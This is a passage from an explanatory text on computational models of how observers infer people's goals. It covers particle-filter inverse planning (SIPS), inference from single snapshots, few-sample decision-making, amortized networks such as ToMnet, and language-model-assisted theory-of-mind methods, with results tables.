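3. She compares each guess's prediction with what she sees, and lowers the weight of guesses that predicted something else.
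4. If a few guesses have most of the weight, she resamples, which drops the weakest.
5. She revives possibilities in two ways. She can try a goal that is close to where the person is now, or go back to about the point where a guess stopped matching the person's path and plan again from there. A probabilistic test decides whether the revised guess replaces the old one.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from extending only the plans that have run out. If a guess already contains the person's next five steps and he takes them, the observer does no more planning for that guess until he has finished those steps.

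Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a softmax policy for every goal in advance and then applies Bayes' rule exactly. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the person's actions, and its average computing time per action.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS correct | Bayesian IRL correct | SIPS time | Bayesian IRL time |
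|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 s | 0.2 s |
| Reaching a gem in a maze with locked doors | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 s | 154 s |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 s | 64 s |
| Attacking a set of servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 s | 1,069 s |

In the taxi task, which has only 125 states, the full calculation was faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the maze and on the servers, it did no better than chance. The server task has about $10^{30}$ states, and the full calculation couldn't explore enough of them to find good policies. When the researchers told it in advance which states the agents would visit, it was right 80% of the time in the maze and 100% on the servers, better than SIPS. A real observer doesn't have that information. SIPS does well without it because it follows the agent and so plans mostly around the states the agent visits.

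The times aren't strictly comparable, because the two programs were written in different programming languages and ran on different computers. But SIPS also explored far fewer states in the maze, about 2,100 compared with the other program's 250,000. A more serious concern is that some of the test data came from simulated agents that planned exactly as SIPS assumes. On paths from five human players, SIPS was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks.

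### Failed plans and other mistakes

A person who plans only a little way ahead can get stuck. In the maze, each key can be used only once. In one example, the agent wants a blue gem behind more than one door. It ignores two keys at the bottom of the maze and uses its only key on the first door, so it can never reach the gem.

SIPS rated the blue gem the most likely goal when the agent turned towards that gem's door, and kept that answer after the agent's plan failed. SIPS's distance estimate ignores locked doors, so it predicts that a short-sighted planner will head straight for the gem. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning favoured the red gem, and stopped updating its probabilities once the agent could no longer reach any gem. Another method, which compares the agent's path with the shortest path to each goal, is often very accurate but took up to 30 times as long as SIPS. In this example,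 it went back to rating all three gems equally likely, although it had already ruled out the red one. In a second example, it chose the only gem the agent could still reach.

An assistant that made this last mistake would conclude that people want whatever they end up with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine acting for people must not treat their failure to achieve a goal as evidence that they never had it. In a pilot study, eight people judged the likely goals behind ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgments, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

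People make other kinds of mistakes too. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues extended the model to include slips, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and temporary confusion about the goal. For example, an agent trying to spell "pear" stacks the letters as "paer". People still inferred that it wanted "pear", and so did the extended model. A softmax model rated "reap" as more likely, because it takes fewer moves to get there from "paer".

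The extended model's correlation with people's average judgments was 0.87 in the maze task (18 people) and 0.86 in the block task (27 people). It was the best model overall in both tasks, but simpler models did slightly better when the only mistakes in the maze were slips. The softmax model also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, perhaps because the agent had to undo only one or two moves and its mistakes looked like slips.

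People seem able to infer an agent's goal without identifying its mistakes. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake, most noticed when it had, but in the block task they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

These experiments give little indication of how many guesses a person considers. The model used 300 particles for the maze and 500 for the blocks, and the researchers averaged its predictions over ten runs. That is a reasonable way to predict a group's average judgment, but a person watching a short animation probably doesn't consider thousands of plans.

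### Inferring a goal from one picture

Sometimes an observer sees no actions at all. If a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with blocks, a person who comes in later can often guess the word from the unfinished stacks. She has to imagine what the builder did before leaving and what he would have done next.

An earlier method, by Lopez-Brau and colleagues, simulates complete journeys from a starting point to a goal and keeps those that pass through the state in the picture. This approach, called rejection sampling, discards most of the journeys it simulates. For a seven-by-seven grid with two entrances, the researchers used over 300,000 simulated journeys per goal. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), Chandra, Chen and colleagues got comparable results from ten.

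To judge a goal $g$ from a picture of the state $x$, their program estimates how likely somebody with that goal was to be seen at $x$. For a world with separate states, this is

$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{\text{past}}\;\sum_{\text{future}} \frac{p(\text{past} \mid g)\; p(\text{future} \mid g)}{|\text{past}| + |\text{future}|}\; p(\text{start})$$

Each past is a path from some starting point to $x$, and each future is a path from $x$ to the goal. The vertical bars in the denominator stand for the length of a path. The program divides by the total length because the picture could show the person at any moment of the journey. The chance that it shows a particular moment is one in five if the journey has five moments, and one in 50 if it has 50.

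There are far too many pasts and futures to add up, so the program samples them:

- **It considers only journeys through the observed state.** It starts at $x$ and simulates the future forwards to the goal. No sample can miss $x$.
- **It traces the past backwards.** From $x$, it picks a state that the person could have come from, favouring moves that make sense for someone with that goal, and repeats this from the new state. It doesn't need to list all the places where the person might have started.
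- **It stops at random.** A past could go on forever, so at each step the program has a fixed chance of stopping.
- **It reweights the result.** Stopping at random makes long pasts come up too rarely. Suppose the chance of stopping is one in five. A past that ends at the first opportunity had a 0.2 chance of doing so, so the program multiplies its weight by 5. One that ends at the second had a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance, so its weight is multiplied by 6.25. A similar correction allows for the program's preference for sensible moves. On average, the estimate is then correct.

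The idea comes from computer graphics. Most of the light that leaves a lamp never reaches the camera, so programs that draw realistic scenes trace rays backwards from the camera until they reach a lamp.

Chandra and colleagues ran three studies with 200 participants each. People looked at a single picture and judged which gem someone wanted in an open grid, which gem someone wanted in a maze with doors and keys, or which blocks an interrupted builder had touched. The program's answers correlated strongly with the participants'. For example, if the picture shows someone next to a green key, both people and the program infer that he wants the blue gem, because he needs that key to reach it.

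Ten samples are enough for some tasks but less accurate for others. The researchers measured how far the program's probabilities after ten samples were from those after 1,000, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.03 for the open grid with two entrances, 0.11 for the maze when the person had no key, and 0.36 for the blocks. Rejection sampling with ten samples scored 0.06, 0.41 and 0.99. Rejection sampling was therefore already fairly accurate on the easy grid with ten samples, so comparing 300,000 samples with ten exaggerates the difference there. The new method helps most on harder problems. With the blocks, rejection sampling sometimes failed to produce a single usable journey in 1,000 attempts.

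### The case for very few samples

In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues argue that people often decide from just one or a few samples, and that this can be the best thing to do. Suppose, given all the evidence, there is a 70% chance a person is heading for the lift and a 30% chance he is heading for the stairs. An ideal observer always says "lift" and is right 70% of the time. An observer who draws one possibility at random from those probabilities says "lift" 70% of the time, so she is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. If she draws three and goes with the majority, she is right in 61% of cases.

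An observer doesn't know in advance how clear the evidence will be, so Vul and colleagues assume that the better answer's chance of being right is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. They also account for time, because an observer who thinks longer makes fewer decisions. The table shows the results for an observer who needs one second to act and a tenth of a second per sample, a ratio they consider realistic for experiments.

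| Samples per decision | Correct decisions | Correct decisions in 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a random guess) | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 67% | 61 |
| 3 | 70% | 54 |
| 5 | 71% | 48 |
| Unlimited | 75% | – |

One sample gives two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing, and further samples take more time than they are worth. This holds when another decision is waiting and a mistake has no consequence beyond a missed reward. The best number of samples rises when each takes little enough time or when there are many options, to as many as 75 in some of the calculated cases.

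Some evidence suggests that people make this trade-off. Vul and colleagues analysed 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay off. They estimated how many samples participants were using from how consistently they chose the better option. Participants seemed to use more samples when more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61. This is only suggestive, since the experiments differed in many other ways and concerned rewards, not other people's goals.

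Vul and colleagues use "sample" to mean an independent draw from the correct posterior, and they accept that producing one may take a lot of calculation. The particles in SIPS are much cruder, and producing one such draw may take many of them. Someone who answers from a single sample may therefore have considered several goals first.

The closest thing to a direct test with goals is a 2024 word-guessing experiment, in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined SIPS with a quick generator of likely words. The version with two particles matched people's guesses best, with an overlap of 0.354, where 1 would mean identical probabilities. But the version with 50 particles scored 0.341, so this is weak evidence that people use two. Exact inference over every word scored 0.31, and two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. The variation in people's answers is better evidence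 that they use few particles. The two-particle version matched that variation best, whereas exact inference gives the same answer every time.

### Errors that would reveal sampling

An observer who takes few samples is likely to overlook improbable possibilities. If there is a one in six chance that a stranger needs urgent help, one sample will miss it five times in six, and three samples will all miss it 58% of the time. She could correct for this by sampling serious possibilities more often than their probability warrants, but she would then think of dramatic explanations too readily. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that, for similar reasons, people's tendency to overweight extreme events may be a rational use of limited time.

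She should also be slow to recover from a misleading start, since she may have dropped the true goal before the evidence for it arrived. The word-guessing experiment included scenarios designed to cause this. In one, the first few blocks misled people, and both they and the two-particle model kept favouring "atom" and "custom". Versions of the model with more particles, which propose more new words at every step, gave up such guesses sooner than people did.

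Other shortcuts can produce some of the same errors, so researchers need tests on which the explanations disagree:

- **Ask the same person twice.** Someone who applies a fixed rule, such as "he wants whatever he last moved towards", should give the same answer both times. Someone who samples should sometimes give a different one. In experiments on general knowledge, Vul and colleagues report, two guesses by the same person had less in common if more time passed between them. They also had less in common if the person had a poor working memory, which would make it harder to reuse an old sample. This counts against the rival explanation that each person simply has a fixed and limited stock of knowledge.
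- **Look at individuals as well as averages.** In one study of how people learn categories, the group's average answers matched an ideal Bayesian reasoner almost perfectly, but each person seemed to be using only one or a few rules. Errors from independent samples tend to cancel out over a group. The plan-predictability bias, which makes people miss a robot's shorter path, did not cancel out in Nakahashi and Yamada's averages, so random sampling alone doesn't explain it. A sampler who thinks only of obvious plans might still make that error.
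- **Give people more time or a larger reward.** A sampler can use these to draw more samples, and her answers should move closer to the ideal. They won't help someone whose rule ignores the relevant evidence altogether.

Chandra and colleagues suggest eye tracking as another test. If people trace journeys backwards from a picture, their eyes may move from the person towards places he could have come from.

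### How far these methods scale

SIPS and the snapshot program both need a model of what each action requires and changes. The snapshot program also needs a way to find earlier states that could have led to the present one, which is easy in a grid but hard when physics is involved. To infer how fast a cart and the pole balanced on it were moving, Chandra and colleagues had to train a neural network to run the physics in reverse. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly*, a 2025 successor to SIPS, uses language to help build the model of the agent for each new situation.

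Both methods also need a quick and reasonably good estimate of the distance to a goal, and SIPS works best if the observed person uses a similar estimate. With the blocks, SIPS was 87% accurate when the simulated person used the same estimate and 43% accurate when he used a much cruder one. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the cruder estimate made his behaviour more random. In the maze, however, SIPS did better when the person's estimate was more accurate than the one SIPS assumed (90% compared with 73%).

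An observer could try to infer the person's limits along with his goals. *More Than Irrational* (2025) does this for memory, using nested particle filters to estimate both how unreliable someone's memory is and what he currently remembers. This makes the model of the person more realistic but gives the observer more unknowns to sample.

The number of possible goals limits these methods most. SIPS used ten particles for each possible goal in its main tests, the largest of which had only 20 goals. The snapshot program needs few samples per goal, but it goes through every goal on the list, so doubling the number of goals roughly doubles its running time. An observer with a generator of likely goals, like the one in the word-guessing experiment, doesn't have to start with the full list, but the generator has to suggest the right goal at some point.

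In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues had a robot use a language model to suggest which dishes a person might want to make. If somebody asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit, the model may suggest fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait, then add or remove dishes as the person continues. The robot plans only a few steps ahead and ignores actions that seem irrelevant to those dishes. It made fewer mistakes than methods that used only words or only actions, with or without a list of 30 possible goals.

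This avoids needing a complete list but leaves out part of inverse planning. The language model scores how well each dish fits what the person has said and done, without explicitly computing whether someone making that dish would have acted differently.

Branch-and-bound can avoid checking every goal without sampling. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) uses this method, which divides the possibilities into groups and calculates the highest score that anything in each group could reach. If that score is no better than the best found so far, the program discards the whole group. It returns the same top answers as a search through every possibility, so it can't lose the true goal through unlucky sampling. But when many possibilities score about equally well, it can discard very few of them and may take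 almost as long as checking them all. A particle filter can stop whenever time runs out and still give an answer, though perhaps a poor one.

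## Learning to recognise goals without planning each time

SIPS and the snapshot program do as little planning as they can, but they start again with every new person. An observer who sees thousands of similar cases could instead learn which goal usually lies behind each kind of behaviour. This approach is called *amortized inference*, and it involves training a system in advance so that it can answer each new case quickly. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over many years.

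### When training pays for itself

Suppose exact inference costs $c$ per case, a trained network costs $n$ per case, and training costs $T$. After $N$ cases, exact inference has cost $cN$ and the network has cost $T + nN$. The two are equal when

$$N = \frac{T}{c - n}$$

If exact inference takes ten seconds per case, the network takes one second, and training takes 25 hours (90,000 seconds), the time saved equals the training time after 10,000 cases. A person who infers the goals of 30 people a day would take about 11 months to reach that number, while an assistant with a million users could reach it on its first morning.

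This calculation assumes that the network is as accurate as exact inference, which it often isn't, and that the cases stay much the same. If the developers had to retrain the network from scratch every 5,000 cases, it would never save as much computing time as its training took. And if exact inference is already quick, as in a small maze with three goals, the network can save little time.

### Training on simulated people

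To learn this way, a network needs examples of behaviour labelled with the right goals, but videos of people don't come with these labels. Researchers usually simulate the behaviour instead. They draw a goal at random, have a planner pursue it, record the actions, and train the network to infer the goal from the first part of the recording.

The man in the corridor shows why this works. Simulate 100 such men with $\beta = 1$, half of whom want the lift on the right and half the stairs on the left. About 44 of the 50 who want the lift will step right, and so will six of the 50 who want the stairs. Of the 50 men who step right, 44 therefore want the lift. That is 88%, the same answer as Bayes' rule gave. A network that learns to predict the goals of men who step right will settle on this figure without planning anything. The usual penalty during training is

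$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

where $g$ is the simulated man's real goal and $q$ is the probability that the network gave it after seeing his actions so far. Averaged over many simulated men, the penalty is lowest when $q$ equals the exact posterior.

But the 88% is right only for buildings where half the people want the lift. In a building where nine people in ten take the stairs, the right answer is 45%, but the network will still give 88%. An observer who uses Bayes' rule can correct for this by changing the prior, whereas the network has learned the prior together with everything else about the simulated men, including how reliably they choose the shorter way.

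### How people reuse earlier inferences

People also seem to save and reuse the results of reasoning. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2014), Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman asked people a complex question about probabilities, sometimes after a simpler question that formed part of it. When the simpler question came first, people answered the complex one faster, and their answer to the simpler question predicted their answer to the complex one. Neither effect would appear if people worked out each answer from scratch.

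Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar effect in *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2018), using pairs of questions about what a scene was likely to contain. The form of the first question changed people's answers to the second, but only if the questions were related. When the researchers also gave people something else to keep in mind, the results suggested that people store a summary of an earlier inference rather than every possibility they considered.

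Reusing earlier inferences should produce particular mistakes. Someone who has just worked out that one colleague left a meeting to take a phone call may be too quick to assume the same about the next one who leaves. In *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), Dasgupta and colleagues described a more general pattern. People sometimes give too little weight to their prior beliefs and sometimes too little to new evidence, which is puzzling if they use one fixed method. The researchers argue that a learner with limited capacity becomes accurate on the questions she meets most often. She learns to rely on her prior beliefs and underreact to evidence if those beliefs have usually been enough to answer the questions, and to neglect them if the evidence usually has been. In an experiment, changing the mix of questions pushed people towards either mistake.

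A waiter in a restaurant that sells almost nothing but soufflés might therefore fail to notice that the chef hasn't separated the eggs. Unlike the chance errors of an observer who takes few samples, his mistakes depend on where he has worked. These experiments were about probabilities in general, so they are only indirect evidence about how people infer goals.

### Recognising social events by sight

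Much of what people notice about each other may come directly from vision. If one person chases another across a park, you seem to see the chase without working out what either of them wants. The motion-cue model in the food-truck study used this kind of visual information, with mixed results.

Manasi Malik and Leyla Isik made a better visual model in *Relational Visual Representations Underlie Human Social Interaction Recognition* (2023). Their model, SocialGNN, is a graph neural network that represents the people and objects in a scene as points and the relations between them as links. It has no planner or model of physics, but it predicted people's judgements of social interactions in both animated and natural videos better than visual networks without the links. In the animations, people judged whether two shapes were friendly, neutral or hostile.

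So people could judge such scenes without inverse planning, although the result doesn't prove that they do. Judging that two shapes are hostile is also easier than working out each one's goal. An assistant might use a visual network to notice that somebody is struggling with a cabinet, but still need planning to work out which door to open.

### ToMnet and its successors

The best-known early network for recognising goals is ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). One part condenses an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers, another does the same for the current episode, and a third uses both lists to predict what the agent will do next. The researchers trained it on many simulated agents with different preferences in small grid worlds. From a few examples of a new agent's behaviour, it could predict what that agent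 would do. In a version of the Sally-Anne task, where objects were moved while an agent couldn't see them, ToMnet learned to predict that the agent would keep heading for the old location.

ToMnet did best on agents like those in its training data. Its lists of numbers are also hard to interpret. Nothing in them is labelled as a belief or a preference, so you can't change a belief and see what the agent would do.

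Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, used a network only to suggest goals and left the decision to a planner. In their main task, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other. Bob is trying either to help or to hinder her, but has to work out which two blocks she wants. The program has to infer from their movements whether Bob is helping or hindering. There are 45 possible pairs of blocks and two aims Bob could have, so exact inference requires separate planning for each of the 90 combinations.

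Their program draws a few goals from the network and then weights each one:

$$w(g) \propto \frac{P(g)\,P(a_1,\dots,a_t \mid g)}{q(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_t)}$$

The numerator is the usual calculation from Bayes' rule. Dividing by $q$, the probability that the network suggests this goal, prevents goals it suggests often from being counted twice.

This weighting also solves the problem in the corridor where nine in ten people take the stairs. After one step to the right, the network will suggest the lift in about 88 of 100 draws and the stairs in 12. Each lift guess has a weight of 0.1 × 0.88 / 0.88 = 0.1, and each stairs guess has a weight of 0.9 × 0.12 / 0.12 = 0.9. The lift guesses have a total weight of 8.8 and the stairs guesses 10.8, which gives the lift the correct share of 45%.

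Using only six of the 90 combinations, the program was about as accurate as exact inference, even though the network alone identified Alice's blocks only about 17% of the time. The program was much less accurate when it drew its guesses at random. If each guess is independently right 17% of the time, ten guesses will include the right pair 84% of the time, compared with 20% for ten random guesses from the 45 possible pairs. ToMnet, which never checked its answer with a planner, did poorly on the same task.

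The program saves up to 84 evaluations per case. If training takes as much computation as 840,000 evaluations, the savings make up for it after about 10,000 cases, ignoring the small amount of computation needed to run the network.

#### Separating beliefs from desires

A more recent successor, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), keeps the network but makes its contents readable. The researchers simulated people walking to 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. Each person had fixed preferences and might wrongly believe some places were closed. The network sees ten of a person's past trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It first estimates the person's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination using only those estimates and the current path. For example, someone who has stopped going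 to a favourite café may think it has closed.

The table shows how often three methods ranked the right destination first. The Bayesian method uses a roughly accurate model of how the simulated people walk, so the researchers treat its accuracy as an approximate upper limit.

| Method | Familiar people, half the path | New people, half the path | New people with new false beliefs, half the path | The same, whole path |
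|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited places | 12.3% | 15.4% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Structured network | 36.3% | 36.1% | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 34.8% | 40.4% | 39.8% | 94.2% |

When the person is halfway along the path, the network nearly matches inverse planning, even for people who were not in its training data. By the end, it does much worse than inverse planning, even though the person is standing at the destination. Doering and colleagues explain that the network averages over every step, so the last one has little effect on its guess.

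The network was poor at finding false beliefs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its reports that were right, was 33%. A version without the belief estimates predicted destinations about as well as the full network. People who show belief neglect can likewise predict routine behaviour.

The belief estimates are useful when someone wants to change what a person does. When the researchers set the network's estimate to "thinks the place is closed", the network gave that destination a lower probability. When they replaced a student's wish to attend class with a wish for food, the prediction shifted towards places to eat. Grace faces this kind of question when deciding what to tell Harold about the food truck. The researchers could train these estimates only because the simulator supplied the true beliefs and preferences, which no record of real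 people would include.

### Language models as recognisers

Language models learn from an enormous number of examples, because people constantly write about what somebody did and why. A model that learns to predict such text learns which explanations usually go with which actions. It can then suggest a goal for almost any situation described in words, without any simulated people. Its developers have already trained it, so the only computation each new use needs is $n$.

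Early results were uneven. MMToM-QA is a test about people looking for objects in a flat. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) reports that people get 74% of the test's questions about goals right, while GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, got 34%. On questions where the person's belief had changed during the search, GPT-4 got 2.7%, far worse than guessing, apparently because it consistently misinterpreted such searches.

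A good score may also overstate a model's ability. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone reasoning about minds must first decide whether to do so and how deeply. In most tests, the question already indicates both choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o how many levels of "she thinks that he thinks" a question involved, it was nearly always right, even on tests with difficult questions. An assistant gets no such hint from a user who simply starts typing. Wagner and colleagues also cite several studies in which small changes to a familiar task changed models' scores.

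Models have improved since. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to build helpers that watch someone do household tasks, guess the goal and fetch things. In simulation, Gemini 3 Flash sped up the tasks by 17.7% and GPT-5.2 by 9.4%, with no special training. But in a simple grid world where a person wants to bring two coloured blocks together, neither model sped up the task. They changed their guesses so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. The researchers ran both models without extended reasoning because a helper has to respond in real time, so these results don't show how well the models could infer goals with it.

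### Language models that propose, and a calculation that decides

Researchers can use a language model for the parts of inverse planning that are hard to program, rather than relying on its first answer. The model generates possible goals and estimates how likely each action would be under each one, and Bayes' rule combines the estimates.

Gelpí and colleagues tested this on a story like the one about the student and the food trucks. Someone walks past an open Chinese restaurant, gets close enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. He most likely prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. Given 20 hypotheses, GPT-4o alone gave this one a probability of 1.2%, or 11.9% if it reasoned step by step. When GPT-4o only estimated how likely each move was under each hypothesis, and a separate program applied Bayes' rule, the probability rose to 48.4%.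 In a version where the Japanese restaurant was open and he turned back anyway, the probability fell to 0.3%. Across ten such stories, the method's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal observer, while none of the models' direct answers correlated reliably with them.

The advantage is clearest when circumstances explain an action. In another example, Carol wants to find out what food her colleague Alice likes. Alice eats plain food three times, for reasons such as illness or a lack of choice, and Thai food once. GPT-4o alone assigned a 62% probability to hypotheses that she likes plain or comforting food, and 5% to her real preferences, Thai and Indian food. The combined method estimates what someone who loves Thai food would have eaten when ill, so it treats the plain meals as hardly any evidence of her tastes. It assigned 37% to her real preferences.

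*AutoToM* also chooses which mental states to include. In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The program has to infer whether she thinks the roses are fresh. Its first model includes only the roses, what she saw and what she believes. It gives a 50% probability that she thinks they are fresh, because it is unclear whether she noticed the damage. The program then adds her goal and her action, since a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't start arranging roses she knew were damaged. It adds a mental state only if the gain in certainty is worth the extra computation.

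| Task | Language model | Model alone | With explicit inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal questions in MMToM-QA (Gelpí and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 34.0% | 67.5% |
| Five theory-of-mind tests (*AutoToM*) | GPT-4o | 63.4% | 80.9% |

Gelpí's method still got only 47% of the MMToM-QA goal questions right when the person being observed had a false belief, compared with 77% for human participants. The final version of *AutoToM* outperformed large reasoning models from 2025 as well as models that answer without reasoning first.

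These methods are slower than a fast guess because they call the language model again for each hypothesis or variable. *AutoToM* needed 53% more text on average when it didn't discard unlikely hypotheses early. The language model's estimates can also be poor when several hypotheses are similar.

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, to keep cost and delay down. A person and a robot build a structure from coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how the structure should look from one side and can't see the other's picture. For each of four pictures the person might have, the model predicts what the person would do and compares this with what they did. Five participants needed 5.2 steps on average with this robot, compared with 6.4 when the robot didn't infer their goal.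 This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study had only five participants and the robot updated its guess only twice per task.

A hypothesis about someone's behaviour can describe a routine instead of a goal. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), Jha, Huang and colleagues have a language model write short computer programs that could explain what a person does, such as "wait for the green light, then go". A particle method then weights the programs by how well they predict the person's actions. If there are five possible actions, and each program's prediction is right 90% of the time with the remaining 10% divided equally among the other four, then each correct prediction multiplies a program's odds by 36 against one that predicted something else. Once one program is clearly the most likely, predicting the next action takes almost no computation. In a grid world, the method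 predicted people's actions as well as other people did. But a program that predicts someone's routine may not reveal the routine's purpose, which an assistant needs to know when the routine breaks down.

### Training with the check built in

A developer can also do the explicit calculation during training and leave it out afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this without telling the network anyone's real goal. After watching some actions $a$, the network proposes goals $g_i$ with probabilities $q_i$ and receives the reward

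$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(a \mid g_i)\,P(g_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

A planner or a language model supplies $P(a \mid g_i)$, the probability of the actions if the person had goal $g_i$. The first sum rewards the network for putting probability on goals that explain the actions and are plausible in themselves, and the last sum rewards it for spreading its probability over several goals.

In the first corridor, the lift and the stairs were equally likely before the man stepped right. The two products for that step are 0.44 for the lift and 0.06 for the stairs. A network that gives the lift 100% gets a reward of −0.82, one that gives each goal 50% gets −1.12, and one that gives the lift 88% gets −0.69, the highest possible. Without the last sum, a network would always get the highest reward by giving 100% to the goal with the larger product.

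A small language model, Qwen3-4B, made household tasks 2.3% faster before this training and 19.1% faster after it. The gain was only 5.2% when the researchers left out the reward for spreading probability, and 10.3% when the network could propose just one goal. The trained model also beat an ordinary model about 60 times its size, which made the tasks 12.3% faster and used more than five times as much computation. That comparison doesn't include the computation used for training.

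Twelve people then did household tasks with different helpers. The trained model made them 19.7% faster and Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main benefit of training is therefore that the model is small enough to run locally, since it didn't help people more than a large general model did.

In the household tasks, a language model judged how plausible each goal was and how well it explained the actions. If the model's judgments about people are wrong, the trained network will learn the same errors, with no labels to correct them.

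Other methods also do without labels. The network in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) learns to estimate a person's changing beliefs by looking for those that would explain each action. In *MetaMind* (2026), an agent infers a goal and beliefs from its own past actions and checks whether they would lead it to act that way again. It then applies what it has learned to others, which risks misreading anyone who isn't like itself. Infants who could pick up toys with Velcro mittens may have similarly learned about reaching from their own actions.

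### Unfamiliar people and situations

Learned recognition is most likely to fail with people and situations that weren't in the training. One of Mangalindan's comparison robots learned its task by practising with a simulated partner that was learning alongside it. The pair solved the task in all ten trials, in five steps on average. With a partner controlled by a language model, the same kind of robot failed in all ten. Only one of the five human participants finished the task with it, and the others gave up in frustration. The robot had learned to work with one partner's habits, and the trials with that partner didn't reveal the problem.

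An explicit check makes a learned system more robust. Jha and colleagues also tested their 2023 program on simulated traffic at a junction, where drivers have to infer what other drivers want and have seen. Using nine hypotheses, it predicted drivers' actions about as well as exact inference with 72. The researchers trained the networks on three attentive drivers, then added a fourth car or made one driver inattentive. The program still did much better than ToMnet in both cases. Even in ordinary traffic, ToMnet never correctly predicted that a driver would honk to warn someone who hadn't seen a car, because that requires working out what the other driver doesn't know.

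However, a check can only compare the goals it is given, and Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped ones. The check also depends on assumptions about how people act. If the same planner produced the training examples and later checks the network's guesses, the check will not catch errors the network learned from the planner.

The calculation can at least give a warning when the right goal is missing. Suppose the man in the corridor can also stop, and that men who want the lift or the stairs each stop one time in 100. If he stops, Bayes' rule leaves both goals at 50%, which looks like ordinary uncertainty. But the overall probability of stopping, which the observer divides by, is only 0.01, so neither goal explains what he did. Perhaps his phone rang. A network trained only to divide its probability between the lift and the stairs would also give 50% to each,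 but it wouldn't provide the total that shows something is wrong. An assistant that keeps track of this total can use the fast guess most of the time and do the slower search for new explanations only when the total is unusually low.

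## How people help others infer their goals

People who know they are being watched often help the observer infer their goals, unlike the man in the corridor, who walked to the lift without caring who was watching. They point, slow down at the important step, explain, correct a wrong guess or answer a question. People start doing this early. In *Showing and giving*, 13 of 25 infants had held up an object to show it to an adult by the age of ten months.

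When a person wants an observer to understand his actions, she can infer more from them. She can ask which goals would make an action sensible, as she would for anyone, and also why he chose it over others that would have served him just as well. For example, a cook washes her hands after touching raw chicken even when she is alone, but when she is teaching a beginner, she also makes sure the beginner sees her do it.

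### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, built a model of this kind of teaching on top of inverse planning. Together with later versions, it describes two people and two observers:

- A *doer* acts only to reach the goal, with softmax choice.
- A *literal observer* uses inverse planning and assumes she is watching a doer.
- A *demonstrator* works out what a literal observer would conclude from each route, and favours routes that lead her to the true goal.
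- A *pragmatic observer* assumes she is watching a demonstrator.

The demonstrator chooses route $r$ for goal $g$ with probability

$$P_{\text{show}}(r \mid g) = \frac{P_{\text{literal}}(g \mid r)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{r'} P_{\text{literal}}(g \mid r')^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how strongly he prefers the most informative route.

Suppose a man stands in a lobby. The lift is one pace forward and one pace left, and the stairs are one pace forward and one pace right. If he wants the lift, he can reach it in two paces by stepping left and then forward, or forward and then left, but a first step forward would also bring him closer to the stairs. The table shows his possible first steps, with $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 4$ and equal priors.

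| First step | Literal observer's probability for the lift | Chance that a doer who wants the lift takes it | Chance that a demonstrator who wants the lift takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Forward | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Right | 0.12 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |

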